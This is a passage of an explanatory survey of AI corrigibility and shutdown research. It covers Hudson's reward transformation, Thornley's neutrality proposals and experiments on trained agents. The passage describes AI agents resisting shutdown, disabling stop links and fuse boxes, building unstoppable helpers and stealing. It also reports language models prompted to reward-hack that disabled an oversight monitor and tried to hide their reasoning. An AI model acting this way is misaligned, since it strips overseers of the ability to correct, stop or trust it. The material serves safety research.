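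Hudson defines a "goal" as a reward function together with its discount factor, and includes the agent's goal in the state of the world. An update changes the goal, and shutdown is the special case in which the new goal is to shut down at once. People send update requests through "designated channels", which the designer chooses. A goal is corrigible if, in every state where the agent has that goal, the same set of actions would be optimal even if updates sent through those channels were certain to leave the goal unchanged. The agent therefore never chooses an action in order to avoid an update.

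The theorem covers "basic" goals, whose reward doesn't depend on which goal the agent has before or after an action. Moving as many boxes as possible is a basic goal. A goal that also awards 5 points for every day it stays unchanged isn't basic, because it directly rewards its own preservation. The transformation can't make such a goal corrigible, but it still removes the reasons for resistance that come from the rest of the task.

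The second half of the theorem also needs Condition 1, which requires that any action in any environment lead to the same probabilities for the environment's next state, whichever goal the agent has. A manager who lends her keys only to agents she knows will stop would violate this condition. Hudson expects violations to favour corrigible agents, since people are likely to cooperate with them more readily.

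Theorem 3.1 then has two parts:

1. For every basic goal G, the transformation constructs a goal G_C that is corrigible.
2. Under Condition 1, take any optimal policy for G. A policy that takes the same underlying actions with the same probabilities, but always accepts updates, is optimal for G_C. It also has the same expected discounted value under G, counting only events up to the first update request.

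The proof of the first part starts from G_C's discount factor of 0, which makes the best actions in any state those with the highest immediate reward. That reward is the value of refusing plus the bonus. An agent that refuses keeps its goal anyway, so making updates ineffective wouldn't change any of these values, and the set of best actions would stay the same.

For the second part, both agents take the same underlying actions, so under Condition 1 any given course of events is as likely for one agent as for the other until a request arrives. The original agent then refuses and carries on, while the transformed one stops or takes up a new goal. In the warehouse, the transformed agent does as well as the original on shifts without a request and scores 0 on the others, so it averages 5 on the original objective, compared with 10 for an agent that always refuses. Hudson's phrase "without sacrificing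 performance" therefore applies only until someone asks the agent to stop. That limit is reasonable, since the manager asks because she no longer wants the agent to pursue that objective.

Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal leads to better performance. If updates were certain to leave the agent's goal unchanged, the transformed goal would have a policy with the highest possible value under G. Any corrigible goal leads to the same actions with or without that certainty, so none can outperform the transformed goal. Another corrigible goal might score higher before an update in a particular case, for example if it favours quick gains and a request comes early, but it would do worse if no request came.

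### Why accepting shutdown appears to cost nothing

Åslund and Carey's constraint lowered the warehouse agent's score by 4 points because the agent had to maintain its stop link. Hudson's transformation avoids that loss because it doesn't require the maintenance. It values each action as if the agent refuses shutdown, and neglecting the link still scores highest. The bonus for accepting adds the same 0.1 to every action, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent neglects the link. The agent would accept a stop instruction, but the instruction would succeed only 10% of the time.

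This agent is still corrigible by Hudson's definition, because it neglects the link only to save itself work and would do so even if stop requests had no effect. But its policy isn't shutdown-compliant at any threshold above 0.10. The transformation gives the agent no incentive to resist shutdown, but a designer must ensure in some other way that the agent is able to shut down.

The designer can first apply the constraint, deleting every action with a shutdown probability below 0.95, and then transform the objective over the remaining actions. The agent then maintains the link and accepts requests, but the 4-point loss returns. Hudson allows additions like this. The transformation addresses only obedience, one of Carey and Everitt's three conditions. The designer has to address the other two, vigilance and caution, through the original goal.

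Valuing every plan as if the agent will refuse shutdown also leads to the same crazy bets. An agent that refused would always collect on the supplier's £100 contract, so the transformed agent will pay any price below £100 for it, even if the manager is almost certain to stop the work first. This agent could really refuse, whereas the causal counterfactual agent imagines an outside intervention, so engineers can check this agent's predictions against experience. That makes the predictions easier to trust, but the contract is still just as bad a purchase.

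### Stopping halfway, and tampering with the goal

So far the agent has accepted updates that take effect after it finishes an action. A manager may also need to stop a forklift halfway across the loading bay. Hudson calls a goal "interruptible" if it also gives the agent an incentive to allow overrides during an action, and proves that every transformed basic goal is interruptible. The agent's reward depends on the value predicted when it chose the action, so nothing that happens during the action can lower the reward.

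An agent rewarded for getting the load across would lose reward by stopping halfway. Hudson proves a general version of this. A goal is consequentialist if its rewards depend on what an action leads to. No interruptible goal can be consequentialist if, for every action, the agent has a close substitute that increases the probability of an update by more than the two actions differ when no update occurs.

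Giving the agent its reward before it acts also removes a reason for it to tamper with itself. Under utility indifference, an agent can raise its compensation for shutdown by convincing itself that it was about to receive a large reward. The transformed agent has already received its reward by the time it could change its beliefs or rewrite its goal so that every box counted as a hundred, so either change would come too late to increase that reward.

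According to Hudson's Theorem 4.1, the protection against goal tampering still holds after some errors in training. Suppose the agent learns to value the number its scoring program produces, rather than the moved boxes. The two goals would look identical in training, where the scoring program was intact. The agent still has no incentive to change the program if Condition 1 holds, the agent is myopic, and it receives its reward between choosing and acting.

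### Agents that the agent creates

A corrigible agent is of little use if it builds an incorrigible successor. Hudson therefore extends the transformation to "secondary agents", which include helpers, successors and anything they create. The first agent can refuse updates to all of them, as well as to itself, without giving anything up. Its actions are valued as if it will refuse. In that case, a stoppable helper would do as much work as an unstoppable one, so the agent gains nothing by building a helper that people can't correct.

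An unstoppable helper could still be easier to build. The extension therefore subtracts a penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible or that would create agents that aren't corrigible. The penalty has to exceed the gap between the highest and lowest values of any action. Suppose idling is worth 0, building a stoppable helper 12 and building an unstoppable one 14. A penalty of 15 lowers the value of building the unstoppable helper to −1, so the agent builds the stoppable one.

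Hudson says this extension doesn't reduce performance when nobody requests an update, but the theorem measures performance on the goal after the designer has subtracted the penalty. On the original goal, the agent in this example loses 2 points. Unlike the bonus for accepting, the penalty also depends on the scale of the objective, so a large enough bug would outweigh it, as with the coffee robot's penalty for tape.

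The designer must also know which actions create such agents. Hudson assumes these actions are known and suggests that, in the short term, they could be those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That definition would leave out creating Holtman's hobby club for building petrol engines, and probably many ordinary programs.

Hudson claims that the basic transformation satisfies four of the five conditions in *Corrigibility* and that the extension satisfies the fifth, which concerns subagents. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* had already described agents that met all five conditions and a sixth that the paper introduced. Hudson adds a proof that the transformed agent works as well as the original until someone requests an update.

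### How this fits with the impossibility results

Turner showed that no objective over three places could give an agent a preference among them and also make it accept every correction. The transformed agent can do both because its reward depends on its decision to accept as well as on how the episode ends. This doesn't contradict Turner's result, which applies to rewards that depend only on how the episode ends.

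Readers of Turner's analysis discussed an intuitive version of the same limit, in which an agent is in a hallway with a switch that people can set to "left" or "right". If they flip the switch to "left" and later back to "right", the agent turns round twice and passes the same spot in both directions. If its utility depends only on where it is, it can't be moving somewhere better both times. One reader pointed out that the agent could still be corrigible if it got a new utility function after each correction. Hudson's model allows this, since an update replaces the agent's goal.

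Turner also found that the problem becomes much easier if rewards can depend on actions. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, gave an example in *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?* (VNM refers to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility.) The agent gets 0 if it disables the correction mechanism, and otherwise a positive reward that depends on where it ends up. If ending up at A, B and C is worth 3, 2 and 1, the agent accepts even a correction to C, because 1 is more than 0.

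TurnTrout noted that manipulating people could still be among the agent's best options. An agent that knew some other way to avoid being sent to C would also have a reason to use it. The transformation doesn't need a list of forbidden tactics, because the agent can refuse a request without doing worse on its objective. It therefore gains nothing by blocking requests in any way that would make it do worse, including ways nobody has thought of.

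In Turner's own environment, though, disabling the mechanism carries no penalty. Once the agent can also refuse without penalty, going straight to A and disabling the mechanism first are both worth 3. The bonus raises both to 3.1 if the agent accepts. The transformed agent is therefore only weakly corrigible in Turner's sense, because it might disable the mechanism by chance. A penalty of 0.01 for disabling the mechanism would make it strictly corrigible.

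Nayebi's impossibility claim applies to agents that add up discounted rewards over time, with a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that maximizes only its next reward is unaffected by the zero reward for being off and the inflated reward from tampering, because both come later. The transformation does not address the third feature of that environment, the catastrophic states with positive rewards. If the original goal makes it worthwhile to pass through one of these states, the transformed goal does too, until someone stops the agent.

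These results all restrict what the reward may depend on. An agent rewarded only for final outcomes may have to resist some corrections, while one rewarded for how it responds to a request need not. Hudson's theorem about interruptible goals similarly rules out consequentialist rewards under its condition.

### Two experiments in grid worlds

Hudson first tested the transformation on small neural networks that move around a grid. In one experiment, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile had a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one tile was a designated channel, but each had a button that disabled it. The agent was meant to disable only the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the designated one. All but one version of the agent could also refuse a shutdown from the designated tile.

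Reaching the goal earned 32 points. Hudson compared the transformation, with a bonus of 8, with an ordinary agent, agents that received an extra 2 or 128 points for shutting down on request, and the agent that couldn't refuse. Each version went through 64 separate training runs. When both tiles were active, the results were:

| Version | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the designated tile |
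|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 89.1% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary agent | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| 2 points for shutdown | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| 128 points for shutdown | 9.4% | 75.0% | 10.9% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |

The tile sent a request only 90% of the time, so the transformed agent accepted nearly every one. It reached the goal in all 64 runs when the designated tile was off from the start, so the training hadn't made it worse at its task. The agent that couldn't refuse usually disabled the tile, as expected from the warehouse example.

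In the 128-point version, shutdown was worth four times as much as the goal, so an optimal agent would have stepped on the tile repeatedly until a request came. The trained agent usually refused shutdown instead. All the versions had started by practising routes on which they refused shutdown, and this one apparently didn't train for long enough to learn what its reward favoured. The comparison therefore reflects how quickly each version learned as well as what its reward encouraged. The transformed agent received its bonus for every accepting choice, even when no request came, which probably made it easier to learn to accept shutdown.

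In the second experiment, an agent earned a point for every fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and an agent that picked it had a 90% chance of being updated to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. The ordinary agent could refuse the update and did so about 94% to 95% of the time. An agent that couldn't refuse avoided the supervised fruit, picking 0.33 pieces on average where fruit was plentiful, compared with 7.82 for the ordinary agent. It also picked about a third fewer pieces of ripe fruit than the ordinary agent.

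The transformed agent accepted the update in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on how much fruit there was. An agent that received 64 points for accepting did nearly as well where fruit was plentiful (96%) but dropped to 74% where it was scarce. This second agent also sometimes ignored ripe fruit beside it to look for supervised fruit that would get it updated. The transformed agent behaved most like an agent that had never received updates, which supports the claim that the transformation doesn't affect performance before a request.

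### A test with language models

Hudson also tried describing the transformed goal to language models in a prompt, without training them on it. The models received coding problems from ImpossibleBench, in which no honest solution can pass all the tests. In every prompt, Hudson instructed the models to pass by exploiting the tests, which is known as reward hacking, and told them that another model would monitor their reasoning and stop the code from running if it detected reward hacking.

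Three models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, attempted 64 problems under each of three prompts. Two of the prompts gave the goal of passing the tests without getting caught, and one of these also offered a way to disable the monitor. The third offered the same way to disable it, but replaced the goal with a description of the transformed one. The averages were:

| | Original goal | Original goal, monitor can be disabled | Transformed goal, monitor can be disabled |
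|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to hide their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

Out of 192 attempts, the models disabled the monitor 141 times with the original goal and twice with the transformed one. The models differed widely. With the original goal, GLM-5-Turbo disabled the monitor every time, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 32.8% of attempts, partly because it often refused. Kimi-K2.5 made nearly all the attempts to hide reasoning, and none of them worked. The monitor detected almost every case of reward hacking under all three prompts.

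The rate of reward hacking stayed near 92%. The theory predicts this because the transformation keeps the original goal, which here was to cheat.

The experiment is only weak evidence that the transformation works. The third prompt asked the models to act as if they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", and they may have just followed that instruction. The prompt also dropped the goal of not getting caught, which would remove much of the models' incentive to hide their reasoning even if the transformation doesn't work. A fairer comparison would keep the original goal and add a plain instruction to leave the monitor alone. Training models on transformed rewards, which Hudson suggests as further work, would be an even better test.

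### Learning the predictions

A designer can calculate the value of every action exactly only in very simple problems. Hudson proposes learning these values with an actor-critic method, in which one part of a network chooses actions and another part, the critic, predicts their value. If no shutdown request arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so most ordinary experience helps train both predictions. To learn what follows a refusal, the system must also experience some refusals. One of Hudson's suggestions is to let some requests fail at random even when the agent accepts, which is much easier to allow in a simulation than in a working warehouse.

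Training also changes the agent's goal, so it too has to go through a designated channel. In Hudson's algorithm, the network stores its experience and learns from it only after taking an action that accepts updates.

Errors in the critic's predictions don't change whether the agent accepts a request, but they can lead it to block one. In the warehouse, the accepting and refusing versions of a plan use the same prediction, so accepting stays 0.1 ahead however bad the prediction is. But the agent leaves the cable alone only because cutting it is worth 1 point less. If the critic overrates cutting the cable by 1.5 points, its value rises to 10.5, and the agent cuts it. Blocking a request must therefore reduce a plan's value by more than the critic's likely error. A bigger bonus doesn't help because it applies whether or not the plan includes cutting the cable.

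A critic trained for accuracy might also steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. Hudson suggests making two critics compete, so that neither gains from influencing the choice. Even if the trained system isn't an optimiser, Hudson expects the transformed rewards to encourage corrigible behaviour, because every accepting action earns more than its refusing counterpart. That seems plausible, and it means the method depends less on an idealised agent than the theorems do.

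### Channels and ways around them

The agent must actually be able to refuse, or at least must make its predictions as if it could. Suppose people override one refusal in five. With an even chance of a request, working directly and refusing is then worth 10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 9, the same as cutting the cable. If people override refusals more often than that, and the agent learns this, it cuts the cable. The manager therefore has to leave the agent able to refuse and rely on training to make sure that it never does.

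The manager might also want a fuse box in case the training fails. But the transformed agent still has a reason to avoid shutdowns that don't come through a designated channel. In the first grid world, disabling the undesignated tile was part of the intended behaviour. If there is a 30% chance that someone will cut the power and ruin a shift worth 10 points, the agent expects to lose 3 points, so it will lock the fuse box if doing so loses it only 1. Designating the fuse box as a channel would require a way for the agent to refuse a power cut without losing points, such as a backup battery, and the manager would then lose her only means of stopping an agent that refuses. It seems better to leave the fuse box undesignated and make it very hard to tamper with.

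The agent must also lose something by blocking a designated channel. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the transformation doesn't discourage blocking when the agent loses nothing by it, and recommends setting up the channels so that the agent loses a lot by disrupting them. The problem is worse when blocking has a side benefit. If the warehouse agent could reuse the cable, and cutting it made the shift worth 10.2, the agent would cut it, collect the bonus for accepting, and never receive a request. This agent would still count as corrigible, since it cuts the cable to reuse it and not to avoid the manager. Carey's robot, which could find a use for the parts of its shutdown button, raises the same problem.

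A designated channel also gives power to whoever controls it. Hudson warns that people could use updates to turn a system away from a socially beneficial goal and towards private interests, so someone has to decide who may send which updates. An agent that accepts everything arriving through the channel will accept forged requests too, unless the channel checks the sender.

Shutting down when asked doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending medicine to the wrong hospital. Hudson suggests combining the transformation with incentives for cautious action, such as attainable utility preservation. Those incentives would change which actions the agent prefers before anyone asks it to shut down, so it might do less of its original task.

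## Removing the preference between shutting down and continuing

Hudson's transformed agent accepts a stop instruction because accepting earns it a bonus. The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes training an agent to have no preference between stopping sooner and stopping later. Such an agent would never give up any part of its task to change when it stops. This should hold for almost any task, including one it should not have been given.

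### From a preference to a reason to interfere

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the coffee robot leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Interfering costs the robot nothing, and staying on is worth 1 to it. Its expected utility depends on what being off is worth:

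| Value of being off | Leave | Prevent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The robot has a reason to interfere unless the two outcomes are worth exactly the same. Thornley's First Theorem generalises this to agents whose preferences may not fit a utility function. It has six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
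- The agent thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do next after each choice.
- It doesn't care about interference with the button in itself, only about the results.
- It is indifferent to moving probability between outcomes that it is indifferent between.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
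- It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first in a gamble between the two.

Leaving the shutdown button alone, preventing a press and causing a press all lead to the same two outcomes, shutting down or continuing, but with different probabilities. An agent that prefers continuing therefore tries to prevent a press, and one that prefers shutting down tries to cause one.

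The Second Theorem makes a preference between shutting down and continuing hard to avoid. It keeps the assumptions about other options and transitivity, and adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are six possible short runs and six long ones, which make 36 pairs. The agent can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, because it is never indifferent between two long runs. It is therefore indifferent in at most six pairs and has a preference in at least 30.

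The Third Theorem drops the assumption that interfering with the button takes no time or effort, since interfering with a real button does. It again assumes completeness, transitivity and independence from other options, and also that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when it shuts down. If such an agent is patient, it will sometimes accept a worse result now to prevent or cause a shutdown later. For example, suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it shuts down before or after a day with no discoveries. It then prefers discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 facts today and shutting down, so it will give up today's 50 facts to stay on.

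Training an agent to dislike interfering with the button may not stop it from interfering. Thornley points out that an agent punished for blocking the button might learn only not to block it, and still build a decoy or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to stay on until someone asks it to stop. If it cares about people's wishes, it won't be indifferent between honouring a request and defying it, so the third assumption fails. Thorstad argues that anyone who concludes that agents will resist even when carrying on would be catastrophic must also assume that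 they will be badly confused about people's wishes or largely unconcerned with them.

This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast. But training may fail by producing an agent that doesn't care about people's wishes, and a shutdown requirement has to cover that case too.

### A lack of preference that survives improvements

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers mint ice cream to pistachio if it always picks mint, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

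Suppose a customer picks at random between mint and pistachio ice cream, but always picks mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. If she is indifferent between mint and pistachio, she will always pick mint with chips over pistachio. But she may still pick between those two at random, in which case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between mint and pistachio, and her preferences are incomplete.

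No single set of utility numbers can describe her preferences, because pistachio would have to be worth the same as both mint and mint with chips, while mint with chips was worth more than mint. The two-part utilities of Benavoli and colleagues can't describe them either, because comparing one part before the other still ranks every pair.

Thornley wants agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is the agent's whole history of states and actions, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A warehouse agent with such preferences always chooses a one-day run with 10 boxes over a one-day run with 6. But it chooses at random between a one-day run with 6 boxes and a two-day run with 1,000, and it would still do so if the 1,000 became a million. The agent must have no preference between runs of different lengths, however much the number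 of boxes changes.

### An agent that will not pay to keep running

An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown wouldn't be safe. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never knows for certain how long it will run under either option. Resistance may fail, and people may leave a cooperative agent running, so both options give some probability to each length of time. The agent can have firm preferences between such options.

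To find out what those preferences are, suppose the shop spins a wheel to choose the customer's flavour, and the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. If the customer has no preference between any of the flavours, she keeps her dollar. Thornley argues that competent agents will follow the same principle, and proves that an agent with POST preferences that does so is "neutral", meaning that it never gives anything up to move probability from one length to another. More exactly, if two options give positive probability to the same lengths, and one is better given some length and no worse given any other, the agent picks that one.

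Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown takes time in which it could have made one:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at each length, so the agent allows it. The agent would still allow shutdown if a bug made every paperclip from the second step worth 1,000, because the totals for the two lengths would be 1 and 2,001 for allowing and 0 and 2,000 for resisting.

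The argument also requires that the agent never choose an option when it prefers another available one, and that some way of allowing shutdown be better than resisting given one length and no worse given the others. Thornley thinks the second condition almost always holds, since an agent that resists could have spent the same resources on its task.

The objective can therefore be wrong in almost any way, as long as the agent doesn't value resistance for its own sake. Unlike a penalty, the method doesn't require a limit on the objective's scores. The same construction can make agents with different objectives choose not to resist, although that doesn't amount to compliance.

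### What a neutral agent may still do

Unlike an agent under a shutdown constraint, a neutral agent ignores how likely shutdown is to succeed. If the manager gives any stop instruction at the end of the warehouse shift, the agent scores higher by neglecting the stop link than by maintaining it, whatever happens afterwards. A neutral agent therefore neglects the link, as Hudson's transformed agent does. Thornley criticises Holtman's agents for having no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands, but neutrality alone doesn't seem to provide that incentive either.

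Neutrality about trajectory length also doesn't make the agent obey. In Thornley's theorems, pressing the button shuts the agent down. If an agent could ignore the signal without penalty, as in Hudson's method, ignoring it would be no worse at any given trajectory length, and a neutral agent might do so. The designer has to build in the response to the signal separately or penalize ignoring it.

An agent may also block shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the best site. Having several ways to shut the agent down would make it unlikely to block them all by chance.

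Subagents are harder to control. Thornley acknowledges in a reply to a reader that POST alone guarantees nothing about them. Perfect copies of the agent will be neutral too, and making capable copies that aren't neutral would probably require a training process that people could notice. The agent also won't sacrifice anything to hide what it is doing. These points are more reassuring about copies than about ordinary programs. In the warehouse, a neutral agent still prefers delegating to outside processes to maintaining the link, even though the manager may then be unable to stop them.

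The definition of shutdown causes a further problem. A neutral robot should still avoid being hit by cars, so Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a specific signal. In one example, a robot will receive that signal at step 5 whatever it does. Crossing a busy road gives it an even chance of a total utility of 4 or 0, while waiting gives it 3 for certain, so it waits. But under this definition, a power cut without the signal is also an accident to avoid. If the stop link fails and the manager tries to cut the power at the fuse box, the robot may have a reason to lock the box.

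### Treating the stopping time as fixed

Neutrality doesn't settle every choice a useful agent has to make. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if the agent shuts down early, and the second if it shuts down late. Thornley therefore adds conditions that lead to a rule called Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent adds up the expected utility given each possible length of time before shutdown, ignoring how likely each length is. Earning the dollar now totals 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting totals 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. The designer can weight some lengths more than others, but has to set the weights in training.

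Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing can change their chance of dying at each moment. That person would still make investments, but might also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. On average, the user gets $100 if the agent works and $3 if it steals. But stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent keeps running, so a neutral agent steals.

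Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not a person goes to jail, they will be glad to have kept the money, so nobody should pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley replies that people can shut the thief down, retrain it to care about breaking the law, and correct any other reckless behaviour in the same way. This works if people can repair the damage, but it wouldn't help the hospital that needed the medicine.

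Hudson objects that Thornley's approach can reduce performance and that it treats surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed even when survival is very unlikely. With equal weights on early and late shutdown, for example, the agent makes the same crazy bet on the supplier's £100 contract as the causal counterfactual agent. A designer who expected the manager to press the button could give late shutdown a weight of 1%, and the agent would then pay only £1. But the weights would be wrong again once the manager took her hand off the button.

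Ignoring probabilities can also lead an agent to resist. Suppose that if a paperclip agent resisted shutdown and survived, it would take this as evidence of its power and expect to make 10 paperclips. Resisting then gives 0 or 10 paperclips, and allowing shutdown gives 1 or 3. Resisting is no longer worse in both cases, and if the cases are weighted equally, its total is higher (10 rather than 4).

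Thornley replies that the agent would do still better by resisting as little as possible. In the example, a feeble attempt to resist would yield 11 paperclips if it worked, but it raises the chance of survival only from 10% to 10.01%. The agent picks this attempt because it ignores its low chance of survival, so the feature that Hudson criticises also makes the resistance almost useless. Thornley also expects agents to be more uncertain about people's cooperation than about their own power. Surviving would then be better news for an agent that had allowed shutdown than for one that had resisted.

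A neutral agent may also prepare in advance to resist shutdown only if it gets good news, which Thornley calls managing the news. Suppose an agent has $2 and is about to see a coin toss. If the toss goes badly, it will run until the end and earn nothing more. If the toss goes well, it could earn another $3, but there is an 80% chance that people will shut it down first. Before the toss, it can build a robot that would cut this chance to 20%. If people shut the agent down early, it has $2 with or without the robot. In the cases where it runs until the end, it averages $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it, so it builds the robot.

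A neutral agent wouldn't pay to resist once the coin has landed, so the problem arises only if the agent can commit in advance. Thornley expects committing to use resources. In the example, with equal weights, the robot has to cost more than about $0.42 to deter the agent.

### Training agents to choose at random

Ordinary training may produce an agent that always picks the same trajectory length, because a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices. Thornley and colleagues' method, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), puts the agent through the same task many times and lowers its reward for repeating a length. The agent can't see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between them and does best by choosing at random. The method also divides the agent's score by the best possible score for the length it chose,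 so that a long run doesn't earn more just because it is long.

After a first test on simple agents in small grid worlds, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried the method on neural networks and language models in *Towards shutdownable agents*. In the grid worlds, agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. The researchers trained them for 100 million steps with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in new grids. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of episode length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 for a fixed choice. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose.

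DReST agents scored about 0.75 on neutrality with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. A fixed split of 79 to 21 would score about the same. The DReST agents scored 0.74 on usefulness with both algorithms, which was 11% higher than ordinary-reward agents scored with PPO and 18% higher than they scored with A2C. This surprised the researchers, because the ordinary agents had been more useful in the training grids.

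The usefulness score leaves out a loss in coin value that Thorstad calls a safety tax. In one of the grids, a short run can reach a coin worth 2 and a longer run can reach one worth 4. An agent that always delays shutdown collects 4, while an agent that chooses each length half the time averages 3, but both get the maximum usefulness score. If the coin in the longer run were worth 1,000, the averages would be 1,000 and 501. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. An agent that maximised coins would prefer longer runs, and they are trying to remove that preference.

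Thornley's account of real choices answers part of the objection. When the agent could run for either length of time whatever it does, it can reliably choose a good investment instead of choosing at random. But it still won't give up anything to keep running, even when people would want it to.

For the language models, Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered two short runs and two long runs, with one good and one bad option at each length. After training, both models almost always avoided the bad runs on 500 new prompts of the same kind. Another 500 prompts tested a choice that was not in the training data, in which the models could raise their expected score by making a later shutdown more likely, but only by accepting a lower score at each run length. A neutral agent would never make this trade, although an ordinary maximiser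 would.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The training clearly carried over to the new kind of choice, but the theory requires the probability of paying to influence shutdown to be 0. If the trained Qwen sampled its answers from these probabilities, it would still pay about three times in ten. A company could bring the rate close to 0 by always taking the model's most likely answer. But the model would then always make the same choice between long and short runs, which counts as a preference under Thornley's definition.

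Control prompts suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when that improved its score given each length, was close to indifferent when it made no difference, and weakly disfavoured it when it lowered the score, roughly as neutrality predicts. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when that improved its score given each length. It may have learned something more like a general dislike of affecting shutdown, which Thornley doubts designers can rely on.

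In an earlier version of the experiment, Llama-3.2-3B could extend its run by influencing a human overseer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. In all these tests the models only chose between written options, so the results don't show what they would do with access to a real stop mechanism.

### Whether the preferences would stay incomplete

An agent with incomplete preferences can trade itself into a worse position. Suppose it has a two-day run with 10 boxes. It may swap this for a one-day run with 6, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for a two-day run with 9. It has lost a box by making two trades it had no objection to. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. An agent that noticed the danger might protect itself by completing its preferences, but if it came to prefer one run length to another, it would again have a reason to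 interfere with the button.

Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing any trade that would leave it with something worse than an option it has already given up. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's choice then depends on what happened earlier. Thornley argues that someone building an agent only needs to care whether the agent can do it. That seems right, but the experiments described above didn't offer the models a series of trades, so they don't show whether training produces agents that stick to such plans.

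Neutral agents violate the independence axiom, under which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't reverse a preference between them. This makes them vulnerable to another kind of money pump, which Thornley accepts could give them a reason to change their own preferences. But changing them would probably be difficult and take a lot of resources. A neutral agent would use the method that takes the fewest resources and wouldn't spend more to hide it, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

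Further training could also complete the agent's preferences, even if the agent never reflects on them. The agent chooses randomly between shorter and longer runs because its training used a special reward and hid its earlier choices from it. If a company later fine-tunes the agent on ordinary tasks where longer runs earn more reward, it will be rewarding the agent for always choosing the longer run. The agent could lose its neutrality while getting better at its work, so the company would need to repeat the neutrality tests after each round of training.

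## Measuring whether shutdown works in a trained system

In the warehouse examples, the designer knew that shutdown would succeed 99% of the time if the agent maintained the stop link and 60% of the time if it delegated. Designers of a trained system have to estimate these probabilities from tests, so a shutdown constraint applies to the estimates. Some estimates will be too high, and an optimiser choosing the best-scoring policy among those that seem to comply tends to pick a policy whose chance of successful shutdown was overestimated.

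### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a company trains 1,000 policies, and each of them truly shuts down with a probability of 0.90. The company requires 0.98, so it tests each policy 50 times and keeps those that shut down at least 49 times. The chance that any one policy passes is

0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.034

About 34 policies therefore pass, about five of them with a perfect record, although none of the 1,000 meets the requirement. The optimiser then selects from the 34.

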